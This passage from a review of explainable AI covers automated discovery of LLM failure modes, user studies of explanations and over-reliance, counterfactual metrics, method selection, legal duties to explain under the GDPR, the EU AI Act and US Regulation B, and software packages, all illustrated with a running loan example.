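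After the search, a language model describes each error, and ProbeLLM clusters the failures by question and error together. For each cluster, a model receives a few typical failures and some from the cluster's edge, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model got right. It uses these to describe the *failure mode*, or recurring pattern. The successes are meant to keep the description from being too broad, which was the risk with the slice of night-time trains that made a network seem to fail on all trains at night.

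Huang and colleagues tested 12 models with 500 new questions each. They found 11 clusters of failures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 2 from existing benchmarks, and 19 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 4. The higher counts probably exaggerate the variety of weaknesses, because making small changes to one question produces a cluster of similar failures. Across five models, 32% to 51% of failures didn't fit any cluster.

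Five people checked a sample of the results. They judged about 94% of the reference answers correct, and in 93% of tests they picked out a failure that came from a different cluster. Even a few wrong reference answers can matter for a strong model. If 6 of 100 questions have a wrong reference answer and the model appears to fail on 29, up to about a fifth of those failures may not be real.

The clusters also depend on the software's settings. Huang and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings. Pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one combination did so, on average, under 55% to 82% of them, depending on the model. They call this robust, which seems overstated for models at the lower end.

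The human checkers rated the descriptions highly for matching the examples, but that doesn't show that the descriptions predict new failures. To test this, someone would have to write new questions that fit each description and measure how often the model gets them wrong.

### A label is not a cause

ErrorMap prompts a language model to summarize the weakness in the tested model's thinking, although the summarizing model sees only the text of the answer. ProbeLLM's descriptions sometimes go further and suggest a root cause. In one cluster, a model designed databases that stored authors' names twice, and the description suggests that it was matching familiar templates without checking the rules. That may be true, but the answers don't rule out other explanations. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that a model's output gives only a partial view of what happens inside it.

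Experiments can provide better evidence. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) adds a suspected source of failure to problems that a model solved and removes it from problems that the model got wrong. It then uses the Shapley formula to divide the effect on accuracy among five suspected sources. In one group of elementary algebra problems, the need to calculate an area had the largest score, at 0.37.

When Yang repeated the analysis on smaller samples, the lists of sources overlapped fairly well, but their order was much less consistent, with rank correlations ranging from 0 to 0.71. A developer could use the list to decide what to test next, but shouldn't rely much on the order. The experiment also can't show why the network does poorly with areas, which would require studying its internal calculations.

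### Can people learn a model's weak points?

A list of failure modes could help users decide when not to rely on a model. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) taught people where GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to fail on exam questions, but the training didn't make them more accurate when they answered with the model's help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*.

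They first checked whether the errors had any patterns to teach. Using existing labels for the topic or skill that each question tested, they looked for groups of questions where the model got at least a third wrong. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such groups, which contained 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had only one, which contained 11.2% of its errors. Both models' errors had patterns, but a lesson about one model may not apply to its successor.

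Next, they tested whether automatic methods could find these known groups. Another model rated how well the descriptions matched each group, from 1 for no match to 5 for a perfect one. A simple method, giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common, scored between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and the data. The clustering method from the earlier study scored between 2.4 and 3.1. Descriptions rated 3 often left out something important, so poor descriptions may help explain why the earlier lessons failed. Methods score higher for finding known groups but don't lose points for reporting false ones.

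Finally, 20 people looked at 20 exam questions and decided whether they would use the model for each. They then studied the descriptions from the earlier study and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at predicting when the model would fail, and the average improvement was large and statistically significant.

This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the study had no comparison group that saw the questions twice without the lesson, and the participants were doctoral students in language technology whom the researchers knew, and their friends. After the lesson, the accuracy of participants' predictions rose from 13% to 87% on general facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because people applied descriptions to the wrong questions.

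Stringham and colleagues argue that how well people predict a model's failures is a better test of the teaching than the accuracy of people and models working together. Predicting failures isolates what people learned, but users need correct answers. Someone who knows that the model will probably get a question wrong may still be unable to answer it without help.

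## Do the explanations help the people who read them?

User studies measure four different outcomes: how much people like or trust an explanation, whether they can predict what the model will do with a new case (*forward simulation*), whether they notice the model's mistakes, and whether they make better decisions. An explanation can improve one of these outcomes without improving the others. For example, a loan officer might like an explanation of why Ana was refused a loan and still be no better at the job.

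An explanation can improve people's decisions without helping them notice a model's mistakes. Suppose a lender's model is right about 80 of 100 applicants, and a loan officer working alone would be right about 70. If an explanation persuades the officer to accept every prediction, the officer will make 80 correct decisions but catch none of the model's mistakes. To beat the model, the officer has to overrule more wrong predictions than right ones. For example, overruling 10 of the 20 wrong predictions and 5 of the 80 right ones would give 85 correct decisions.

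### Feeling that you understand a model

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught 200 people how a simulated AI sorted line charts into two classes. The class depended on one peak or valley hidden among random ups and downs, and a heatmap highlighted where to look. For three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the highlight so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right place. After 20 practice charts with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more.

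People with fully correct heatmaps averaged 69%, where guessing would score 50%. The groups with 70% and 55% correct heatmaps averaged 54% and 53%. Yet 40% and 37% of people in these groups agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with fully correct heatmaps. The group with 85% correct heatmaps averaged 63%, too close to the top group's score for a firm conclusion.

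Even with a perfect heatmap, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the charts correctly, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. Nine described a wrong one, though some of them may have found the pattern hard to put into words. Every group saw some kind of heatmap, so the study can't show whether a poor one is worse than none. It does suggest that an explanation can fail because of low fidelity, and can fail even when fidelity is high.

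Trust is also only weakly related to explainability. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combines 90 studies and reports a correlation of about 0.2, so explainability accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in trust. More trust would also be a bad result if the model were wrong.

### Do automatic metrics match what people like?

Developers usually judge counterfactuals by automatic metrics such as proximity and sparsity. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such metrics with the opinions of 167 people. The researchers used the prototype method to generate counterfactuals for datasets on mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, then picked 85 that varied widely on the metrics. Each participant rated 12 of them for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and overall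 satisfaction. The five ratings were so similar that the researchers also averaged them into one quality score.

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only one metric had a significant correlation with this score, at 0.31. It measures how much closer the changed case is to its new class than to any other class. The correlations for the other six were all smaller than 0.1. Results for the separate datasets pointed in different directions:

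| Dataset | Counterfactuals | Main correlations with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 30 | −0.38 to −0.64 for the number and size of changes, among others |
| Obesity | 30 | 0.37 to 0.52 for the variety of changed features, among others |
| Heart disease | 25 | None significant |

Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. This may be backwards, because the researchers don't mention reversing their response scale, which ran from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"). Without a reversal, the negative correlations would mean that people preferred larger changes to the mushrooms. Either way, a metric that matches people's preferences on one dataset can fail to match them on another.

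Combining the metrics didn't help. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of predictive model and measured R² on counterfactuals the models hadn't seen. A negative R² means the model predicts worse than always guessing the average rating. Random forests did best, but even they averaged −0.47. For satisfaction with the heart disease counterfactuals, one combination of three metrics reached 0.33, but it was the best of 127, so the result was probably partly luck. Using more than three or four metrics made the predictions worse.

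Each dataset had only 25 to 30 counterfactuals, which limits what these failures show. A sample of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, but a much lower chance of detecting a moderate one. Liedeker and colleagues would have needed about 89 counterfactuals per dataset to detect a set of seven metrics that explained 15% of the variation in ratings. With so few, a model that uses all seven metrics can overfit badly even if they contain some useful information. The metrics are therefore unlikely to be a close substitute for asking people, but they could still be a weak one. The study also measured only what people liked, and a metric that doesn't predict liking might still predict whether a counterfactual helps someone.

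People's ratings of a counterfactual explanation's other qualities largely predict how satisfied they are with it. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025), 206 people rated 30 counterfactuals on satisfaction and seven other qualities. The other qualities together explained 76% of the variation in satisfaction. The strongest predictors were feasibility, meaning that a person could make the suggested change, and trust that the change would have the promised result. Each additional point on either was associated with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction. Without those two, the remaining qualities still explained 58% of the variation.

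Part of this result must reflect a general impression, because people who like an explanation tend to rate it highly on everything. The result also can't replace user studies, since the ratings come from one. But it does show what the usual metrics leave out. Proximity, for example, treats a small change as easy regardless of who has to make it.

### How much effort does a change take?

One remedy is to give each feature a personal weight w for how hard it is to change:

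$$\text{cost}(x, x') = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{|x_i - x'_i|}{\text{range}_i}$$

Suppose incomes span a range of 100 and debts a range of 50. Without weights, raising Ana's income by 10 and cutting her debt by 5 each count as a change of 0.1. If she finds income three times as hard to change, the weighted changes become 0.3 and 0.1, and the lender should suggest repaying debt.

Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested this idea on imaginary loan refusals. In a pilot, 20 people chose between pairs of counterfactuals. They picked the one that was closer by unweighted distance about 64% of the time, but the one that was better by the researchers' weights, which were guesses about effort, only 36% of the time.

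In the main study, 41 people first made 25 choices, from which the researchers estimated each person's weights. In a second session, participants preferred the counterfactual that scored better under their own weights to the closer one 80% of the time. They also had limits on how much they could change; one person said that raising income by more than 20% would take a new job. Rounding the figures made no difference to participants' choices.

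Choudhury and colleagues then built a model that first rules out changes beyond a person's limits and then picks the easiest of the rest. It predicted 27 of 32 choices (84%), but those choices came from the same sessions that had inspired the model. Even without that problem, a sample this small is compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 93%. The evidence for personal weights is stronger. A lender could collect these weights with a few minutes of questions, though nobody has checked whether applicants would then follow the advice.

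### Which kind of explanation works best?

No type of explanation consistently performs best in objective tests. In *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 people used a small decision tree, the weights of a linear model, or a mixture of the two to understand a neural network. The tree and the linear model each agreed with the network on 90% of the cases shown. Participants predicted the network's decisions, sometimes with the explanation on the screen and sometimes from memory. They then tried to reverse its decisions by changing one feature.

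| Task | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predict decisions about wine, from memory | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Predict decisions about mushrooms, explanation visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Reverse decisions about wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |
| Reverse decisions about mushrooms | No significant difference | |

People given rules did much better when they could see them, while people given weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view. Bin Rawshan and colleagues think weights suited the wine data because its patterns are closer to straight lines. So the choice between rules and weights depends on the model and on whether people will have the explanation in front of them. The percentages are probably too high, because the researchers excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension check on the explanations.

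Counterfactuals have had mixed results too. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated house prices with an AI's help. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw feature importance scores, a single counterfactual or an *interval* counterfactual, which gives a range for each feature. For Ana, an interval counterfactual might be an income of 40 to 45 with a debt of at most 10. Only the interval group estimated prices significantly better than the group without explanations. When participants predicted the AI's price for new houses, no group did better than any other.

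The interval group also let the AI decide more often. Röber and colleagues present these results as showing clear superiority, but the differences between the kinds of explanation weren't significant. The better estimates may have come partly from following the AI more closely, since participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own judgment. If so, the same habit would be harmful with a worse AI.

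*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared examples, feature scores, rules and counterfactuals in an experiment where 288 people accepted or rejected loan applications with advice from an AI. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy by the paper's own threshold. Counterfactuals and feature scores came closest, with similar estimates, although participants found counterfactuals harder to understand. The paper's claim that counterfactuals improved accuracy comes from a follow-up analysis, in which the gain was smaller when the AI was right. If that holds up, counterfactuals may help people most when the AI is wrong.

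The AI's stated confidence had a clearer effect than any explanation. People followed confident predictions more often and were more accurate on them. Paterakis and colleagues also describe an experiment in which explanations improved decisions no more than the confidence score alone. A lender should therefore compare any explanation with a confidence score, which is much easier to produce.

The choice of test can also change the result. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of recommendations for groups, had people predict a model's output, find counterfactuals and detect errors. Finding a counterfactual took nearly two minutes on average, about twice as long as predicting an output, and people made more mistakes doing it. A study that used only one of these tasks could easily have reached a different conclusion about how well people understood the model.

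### Accepting wrong advice

Two older experiments made researchers worry that explanations could do harm. As Karolczak and Stefanowski recount, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see how a model weighted its features were worse at detecting its errors than people who couldn't. Bansal and colleagues found that attributions didn't improve the joint performance of people and AI, and made people more likely to accept wrong predictions.

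Other work from that period found little benefit. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that the AI's predictions tended to help people, but explaining them added nothing. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) reached the same conclusion in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In the loan officer example, that means fewer than 80 correct decisions.

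Later results are less uniform. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis with 4,589 participants, notes that some studies report improvements and others negligible or negative effects. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a reason for the difference. It reanalysed two experiments by asking what an explanation could tell people that they didn't already know. When people had to spot deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. When they judged whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations added almost nothing useful to what people could see for themselves, and accuracy barely improved. The paper suggests first testing people without explanations to find out what they miss, then choosing explanations that supply it.

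A readable model may make errors easier to correct if people know something that the model doesn't. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave 42 people a readable model with systematic errors that participants could identify and compensate for. They significantly outperformed the model. It made no difference whether they got help from a chat assistant or from a set of questions and answers. But both groups had the readable model, so the experiment can't show how much its readability contributed.

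### Would experts do better?

Most of these participants were unfamiliar with the task. Those in Cau and Spano's study rated their familiarity with loan applications at 1.8 out of 5 on average, and several of the other studies recruited people from the same online platform. A loan officer or a radiologist knows the subject and has months to learn where a model fails, but experiments rarely allow time for such learning. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) counted only ten studies that told participants how well they were doing during the main task.

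This is a fair objection to the exact percentages, but the limited evidence on experts is only partly reassuring. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which incorrect explanations made people worse at identifying birds, and non-experts were affected most. But Karolczak and Stefanowski cite a study in which data scientists, who should know the limits of these tools, also trusted attributions blindly.

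In Domnich and colleagues' data, people with medical training or machine learning experience also rated explanations differently from everyone else. Their paper cites an earlier survey in which doctors preferred the explanations with the most causes, which score worst on sparsity. None of these experiments involved loan officers or clinicians using explanations in their daily work, so a hospital can't assume that its staff will behave like online volunteers or that they will do better.

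### Making people think first

If people accept advice too quickly, a system can use *cognitive forcing functions*, which interrupt quick judgments and make people analyse the case. According to Karolczak and Stefanowski, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) showed that these functions reduce over-reliance. In a related design, people decide alone before they see the AI's advice, then choose whether to change their minds.

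Participants in that study changed the ingredients of a meal to lower its carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI. Cau and Spano report that people who enjoy effortful thinking did better than others, even though they trusted and liked the forcing functions less than ordinary explanations. A company that chose its design by satisfaction ratings might therefore reject the one that worked. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) showed people an explanation without a recommendation, so that they had to reach their own conclusion. This helped people learn the task, but again mostly those who enjoy effortful thinking. In Cau and Spano's own experiment, which used ordinary explanations, this trait made no difference to accuracy.

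Karolczak and Stefanowski hope that prototypes will also make people stop and check, but an earlier stock-trading experiment by Cau and colleagues (2023) counts against this. Participants accepted wrong but confident advice more often when it came with examples than when it came with feature scores or rules.

A lender could test any of these designs by mixing past applications with known outcomes, including some that the model got wrong, into its loan officers' work. It would learn much more by counting how many wrong predictions the officers accept, and how many right ones they overrule, than by asking whether they like the explanations.

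## How do practitioners choose among the methods?

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organizations. The organizations most often explained their models with feature importance. These explanations mostly went to engineers who were debugging a model, and seldom to the people the model affected.

Even specialists can misread familiar tools. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use SHAP and a readable additive model, and surveyed 197. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted the charts too much.

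Both studies are six years old and neither used a random sample, so they can't show how many companies use counterfactuals or error trees today. They are still a reason not to pick a method just because it is popular.

### Starting from the question

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) proposed starting from what the reader of an explanation wants to know. They interviewed 20 designers who worked on AI products at IBM and compiled a *question bank*, grouped by type. Some questions are about the data, the output or the model's accuracy. Others are about how the model works overall, why it made one prediction and not another, or what would happen if an input changed. The other two types cover what would produce a different result and how much could change without affecting the result.

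Liao and colleagues later turned this into a procedure in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021). A team collects questions from users, sorts them by type, matches each type to methods that address it, and tests the design with users. For example, a user who asks what would change the result needs a counterfactual, while one who asks what could change without affecting the result needs something like an anchor.

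It can be hard to tell which question someone is asking. If a lender refuses Ana a loan and she asks why, she may want to know what lowered her score, what would have got her the loan, or whether the lender treats people like her differently. SHAP can help with the first, a counterfactual with the second, and a comparison of approval rates with the third. Asking her what she plans to do with the answer would help a practitioner choose among them.

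Paterakis and colleagues extend the question bank to the whole machine learning workflow. Their framework has 112 questions across six components and is meant for three kinds of reader, who are data scientists, data analysts, and experts in the subject who rely on the results. The table gives an example question the lender might face for each component.

| Component | Example for the lender |
|---|---|
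| Data | Do self-employed applicants report income in the same way as employees? |
| Analysis set-up | Why does the model use total debt and not monthly repayments? |
| Learning process | Which other models did the developers try? |
| Model output | Why did Ana score 10? |
| Model quality | How often is the model wrong about people under 30? |
| Communication channel | Should Ana get a letter, a chart or a conversation? |

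SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals address only the question about model output. Error analysis addresses model quality, and for several of the other questions, practitioners need good records more than an algorithm.

Paterakis and colleagues think misunderstandings are worst when engineers hand over their results. The engineers may supply a ranked list of features and believe they have explained the model, but the people who have to act on the results want to know how a feasible change would affect the prediction, or whether they can trust the data in all conditions. Paterakis and colleagues propose an AI agent that runs the explanation tools and rewrites the results for each reader. This could save a lender a lot of work, but a fluent summary can easily present a SHAP score as a claim about causes, so somebody would have to check the text against the numbers.

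### What else narrows the choice?

Several methods usually suit the same question. For instance, both partial dependence (PD) and accumulated local effects (ALE) can show how predictions change with debt. The other criteria help practitioners choose between them.

| Criterion | What to check | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What will the reader do with the answer? | Determines the family of methods |
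| Reader | Does the reader know the model, the subject or neither? | A developer can use curves, but an applicant needs a few plain sentences |
| Data type | Is it a table, images or text? | Pixels have no meaning by themselves, so images need patches, concepts or examples |
| Correlated features | Would changing one feature alone create impossible cases? | Favours ALE and conditional importance over PD and plain permutation |
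| Access | Are the training data, outcomes or derivatives available? | Influence scores need training data, and error analysis needs outcomes |
| Computing cost | How soon does the reader need the answer? | Slow searches suit audits better than live decisions |
| Stability | Does the answer change with a new random seed, a small change in the input or retraining? | Favours exact methods, or a range instead of a single figure |
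| Cost of an error | What happens if the explanation is wrong? | A high cost favours a readable model or direct tests of the model |

Limited access can rule out a method, however well it suits the question. For example, an outside auditor who can only submit applications and read the decisions can't calculate influence scores.

The harm a wrong explanation can do depends on who uses it as well as on the method. A developer misled by an importance score may lose an afternoon investigating the wrong feature, while a regulator who wrongly concludes from the same score that a model ignores race may leave thousands of applicants to suffer the consequences. A quick, approximate method can therefore be fine for debugging but unacceptable for an audit.

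### Scoring the methods for a fraud system

In *Explainability Solution Space*, Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026) try to turn such criteria into a calculation. Their example is a bank's fraud model, which has 200 milliseconds to score each card payment and explain the result. They rated five methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties: auditability, traceability, comprehensibility, actionability, fidelity, usefulness for debugging, and efficiency.

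They then combined the ratings into separate scores for compliance (C), users (U) and developers (D). The user score, for example, is 0.6 × comprehensibility + 0.4 × actionability, which gives counterfactuals the maximum of 5. Because the model blocks payments without waiting for a person's approval, they raised all the compliance scores by 15% and the user scores by 10%, up to a limit of 5. The last step is equivalent to

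$$\text{total} = 0.4\,C + 0.4\,U + 0.2\,D, \qquad \text{value for cost} = \text{total} \times \text{efficiency}$$

| Method | Compliance | Users | Developers | Total | Value for cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 3.91 | 3.30 | 4.70 | 3.82 | 15.3 |
| Counterfactuals | 2.76 | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3.80 | 11.5 |
| LIME | 2.76 | 4.40 | 3.50 | 3.56 | 10.8 |
| Similar past cases | 2.30 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 3.52 | 10.7 |
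| Surrogate tree | 5.00 | 2.86 | 3.80 | 3.90 | 7.8 |

Mestre and colleagues recommend SHAP for every payment, counterfactuals for blocked payments that are disputed or go to an analyst, and a new surrogate tree each week for compliance records.

The ratings are judgements that Mestre and colleagues based on the literature and expert opinion, without analysing new data. They describe the system as one that a European bank uses, but later acknowledge that it is a representative profile rather than a specific deployment. The running times are also typical figures.

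Nearly all of SHAP's lead over counterfactuals comes from its efficiency rating of 4, compared with their 3. If SHAP also got 3, its value for cost would be about 11.5, level with counterfactuals. SHAP's score for developers is also miscalculated as 4.7 when the formula gives 4.9, but correcting it raises the total only from 3.82 to 3.86.

Mestre and colleagues find it encouraging that an earlier case study, about employees leaving their jobs, led to the same recommendation. But both studies used the same formulas, multipliers and property ratings, so they were likely to agree whether or not the ratings were right.

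Some of the compliance scores are also hard to accept. Surrogate trees get the maximum, even though a tree can imitate a model's decisions while using different features. Counterfactuals score much lower, but the EU's highest court has suggested telling people something very similar. The seven properties also don't cover misuse. One sample explanation would be useful to a thief with a stolen card, because the bank tells the cardholder that it would have allowed the payment if the amount had been below £120 and the merchant had been in the cardholder's country.

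Giving different readers different explanations is still sensible, but a bank can decide to do that without calculating scores. A team that does use scores like these should change each rating by a point and check whether the highest-scoring method changes.

### When two methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists about conflicting explanations. In tests, popular attribution methods often disagreed about which features mattered most for a prediction, their order of importance, or the direction of their effects. Practitioners tended to resolve these conflicts with ad hoc rules, such as relying on a favourite method.

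Practitioners should first check whether the methods answer the same question. For Ana, LIME gives income +1 and debt −2, while SHAP gives both −10. The two agree, even though LIME seems to make debt twice as important as income and SHAP seems to make them equal. LIME gives slopes, and multiplying each slope by Ana's distance from the average applicant gives the SHAP values, 1 × (40 − 50) = −10 for income and −2 × (15 − 10) = −10 for debt.

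If the methods answer the same question, an analyst can test them on a model whose workings are known. The lender could apply both methods to a formula that ignores postcode, using data from its actual applicants to keep the correlations between features. A method that gives postcode a high score can't be trusted, on this data, to show which features a model uses. The analyst should apply the methods to the formula itself and not to a new model trained on its results, because the new model might actually use postcode as a substitute for income.

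Practitioners can also test explanations against the model by changing the features identified as important and measuring how much the predictions change, though such tests can be biased. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) uses 32 datasets to compare LIME, SHAP and *feature ablation*, which replaces one feature at a time with its average and records how much the prediction changes. The table shows average results for some of the more accurate models, on cases that every model classified correctly.

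| Test | LIME | SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between scores and changes in the prediction (higher is better) | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Effect of removing the top-rated features first (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Change in the explanation after a tiny change in the input (lower is better) | 0.18 | 1.36 | 0.64 |

Feature ablation scores much higher than the other methods on the first test, but Pereira and colleagues point out that the test and the method both work by altering features and recording the effect. On the second test, the three methods score almost the same. An analyst who ran only the first test would have trusted feature ablation far too much.

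LIME's explanations changed the least but matched the model the worst on the first test. Stability alone is therefore a poor criterion, since a method that gave everyone the same scores would be perfectly stable. SHAP's instability may be partly due to the settings, because Pereira and colleagues used only 200 samples per explanation on datasets that averaged 93 features. When Patel ran both methods repeatedly on the same cases, LIME was less stable than SHAP.

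If the disagreement remains, the analyst should report both results along with the settings used. Averaging the results makes little sense if the methods measure different things. Choosing the more plausible result is risky because the surprising one may be important, as it was with asthma and pneumonia. Sometimes the methods agree on a weaker claim, such as that debt is one of the two most important features, which the analyst can safely report.

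### Legal duties to explain

The law can require a particular kind of explanation, regardless of what developers prefer. The main EU ruling arose after a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the information she received even suggested that her credit was good.

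In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on them. A company that makes such a decision must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used, even if its model is complicated.

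Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. That sounds like a counterfactual. The Court didn't require counterfactuals in general, and it left the Austrian court to decide whether this would be enough in the woman's case. The words "actually applied" also suggest that a plausible but inaccurate surrogate would be risky.

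The Court also limited the use of trade secrets as an excuse for withholding information. A company that considers some of the information secret must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a second right, which lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to most of the high-risk uses on the Act's list, if the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to Leaseurope, a leasing trade body, systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The right can cover decisions in which a loan officer has the final say, which the GDPR right may not.

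It is unclear whether Ana could use Article 86 yet. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act began to apply in general. An amendment that took effect a few days earlier postponed the rules for classifying high-risk systems, and most of the duties attached to them, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The Council of the EU's (2026) text doesn't postpone Article 86, but the article relies on the postponed rules to define a high-risk system. The same text seems to exempt systems in use before the postponed date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender that keeps its current model might therefore never have to answer a request under Article 86, though the GDPR would still apply to its fully automated decisions.

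In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders that refuse credit to send an *adverse-action notice* with the specific principal reasons. It isn't enough to say that the applicant's score was too low. In a 2023 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) repeated that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the CFPB's guidance in an earlier circular on complex algorithms was that lenders can't excuse themselves by saying their technology is too opaque to understand.

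The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* notes that the withdrawal isn't necessarily final. The circulars only interpreted Regulation B, so the duty to give specific reasons remains. NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn guidance in court. Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026, but the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* don't concern these notices.

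The EU and US rules therefore call for different outputs. A European lender might be able to satisfy the GDPR by telling Ana that a debt of 10 would have changed the result. A US lender has to give her the main reasons for the refusal, but doesn't have to tell her what would have led to approval.

### Software

No single package covers every family of methods. The table compares five well-known ones.

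| Package | Language | Main coverage | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterpretML | Python | Readable models, especially EBM, plus SHAP, LIME and PD | Counterfactuals, examples |
| Alibi | Python | Anchors, several counterfactual methods, ALE, PD, SHAP, prototypes | Readable models, error slices |
| DALEX | R and Python | Attributions, ICE, PD, ALE, permutation importance, comparisons between models | Counterfactuals, examples |
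| iml | R | ICE, PD, ALE, permutation importance, H-statistic, surrogate trees, Shapley values | Counterfactuals, which need a companion package |
| Responsible AI Toolbox | Python | Error trees and heatmaps, feature importance, DiCE counterfactuals, fairness measures | ALE, anchors |

For a lender that works in Python, the Responsible AI Toolbox is well suited to a first look at errors, and Alibi has the widest choice of local explanations. InterpretML is the obvious choice for building a readable model. Pereira and colleagues note that most explanation libraries do little to evaluate the explanations they produce. Of the packages they compared, Quantus offered the most evaluation measures, although many were designed for images.

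Licences and default settings can change between versions. In January 2024 Seldon, the company behind Alibi, replaced Alibi's open-source licence with one that restricts commercial use in production. A month later, InterpretML changed how it fits EBMs by default. Before relying on a package, a lender should check its licence, the date of its latest release and whether it runs on current versions of Python or R. The lender should also record the version number with every explanation it may have to defend.

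### One model, three readers

A developer can read the lender's formula, income − 2 × debt with a threshold of 20, without help from effect curves, which would only show two straight lines. The developer wants to know where the formula is wrong, and finding out requires repayment records.

If an error tree shows high error among self-employed people under 30, and new cases confirm the problem, the developer then has to find the cause. Suppose a self-employed borrower reports an income of 60 and a debt of 15, but can rely on earning only 45. The formula gives a score of 30, so the lender approves the loan. With the reliable income, the score would have been 15. SHAP would show that the high income raised the score, but not that the income figure was the problem. If the lender switched to boosted trees, the developer would also need ALE curves, importance scores from held-out data and a search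 for segments where the curves differ.

A regulator wants to know how the lender treats different groups. The formula contains no postcode, so changing an applicant's postcode can't alter the score. But suppose applicants in each of two districts owe 10 on average, while average income is 55 in the first district and 45 in the second. The average scores are then 35 and 25, so the second district will probably have more refusals. The regulator therefore needs approval and error rates for each group as well as the formula. Whether a difference is unlawful is a separate question, and Regulation B stopped recognizing claims based only on a policy's unequal effects in July 2026.

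If the model were a black box, the regulator should ask to run it rather than accept the lender's charts. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* argues that post hoc explanations can't certify that a model reasons fairly. In its example, the model approves two applicants who differ only in protected group, but it penalizes one more for debt. Approval rates alone wouldn't reveal this. A regulator with access to the model could raise the debt in both applications and see whether the model refuses one at a lower debt than the other.

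Ana needs an explanation of her own decision, not curves or group statistics. A European lender could write that it used her recorded income of 40 and debt of 15, and that she scored 10 but needed 20. It could add that it would have approved her with a debt of 10 or an income of 50. In the same letter, the lender should tell her how to correct a wrong figure or contest the decision, and warn her that the model may change before she applies again.

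A US lender would have to list both her income and her debt as the principal reasons. It couldn't send only the counterfactual about debt, because that leaves out her income, which lowered her score just as much.
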